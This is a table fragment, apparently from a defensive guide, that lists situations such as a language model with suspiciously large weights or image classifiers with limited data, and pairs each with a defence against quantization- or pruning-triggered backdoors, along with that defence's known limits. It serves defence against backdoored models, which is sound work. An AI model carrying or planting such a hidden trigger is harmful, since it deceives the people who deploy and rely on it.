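| Language model with suspiciously large weights | Reject the model | Some clean models also have large weights, so compare with the public base model first |
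| Image classifier, unlabeled clean images | Layer-wise activation correction | Failed in one 4-bit case, and doesn't stop ordinary or pruning-triggered backdoors |
| Image classifier, about 100 labeled images, compression method not yet known | Logit-Margin Repulsion | Assumes one target class, with little evidence on pruning |
| Image classifier, images for measuring accuracy but no hardware for training | QVec with the largest α that passes a preset accuracy limit | Nobody has published results for this way of choosing α |
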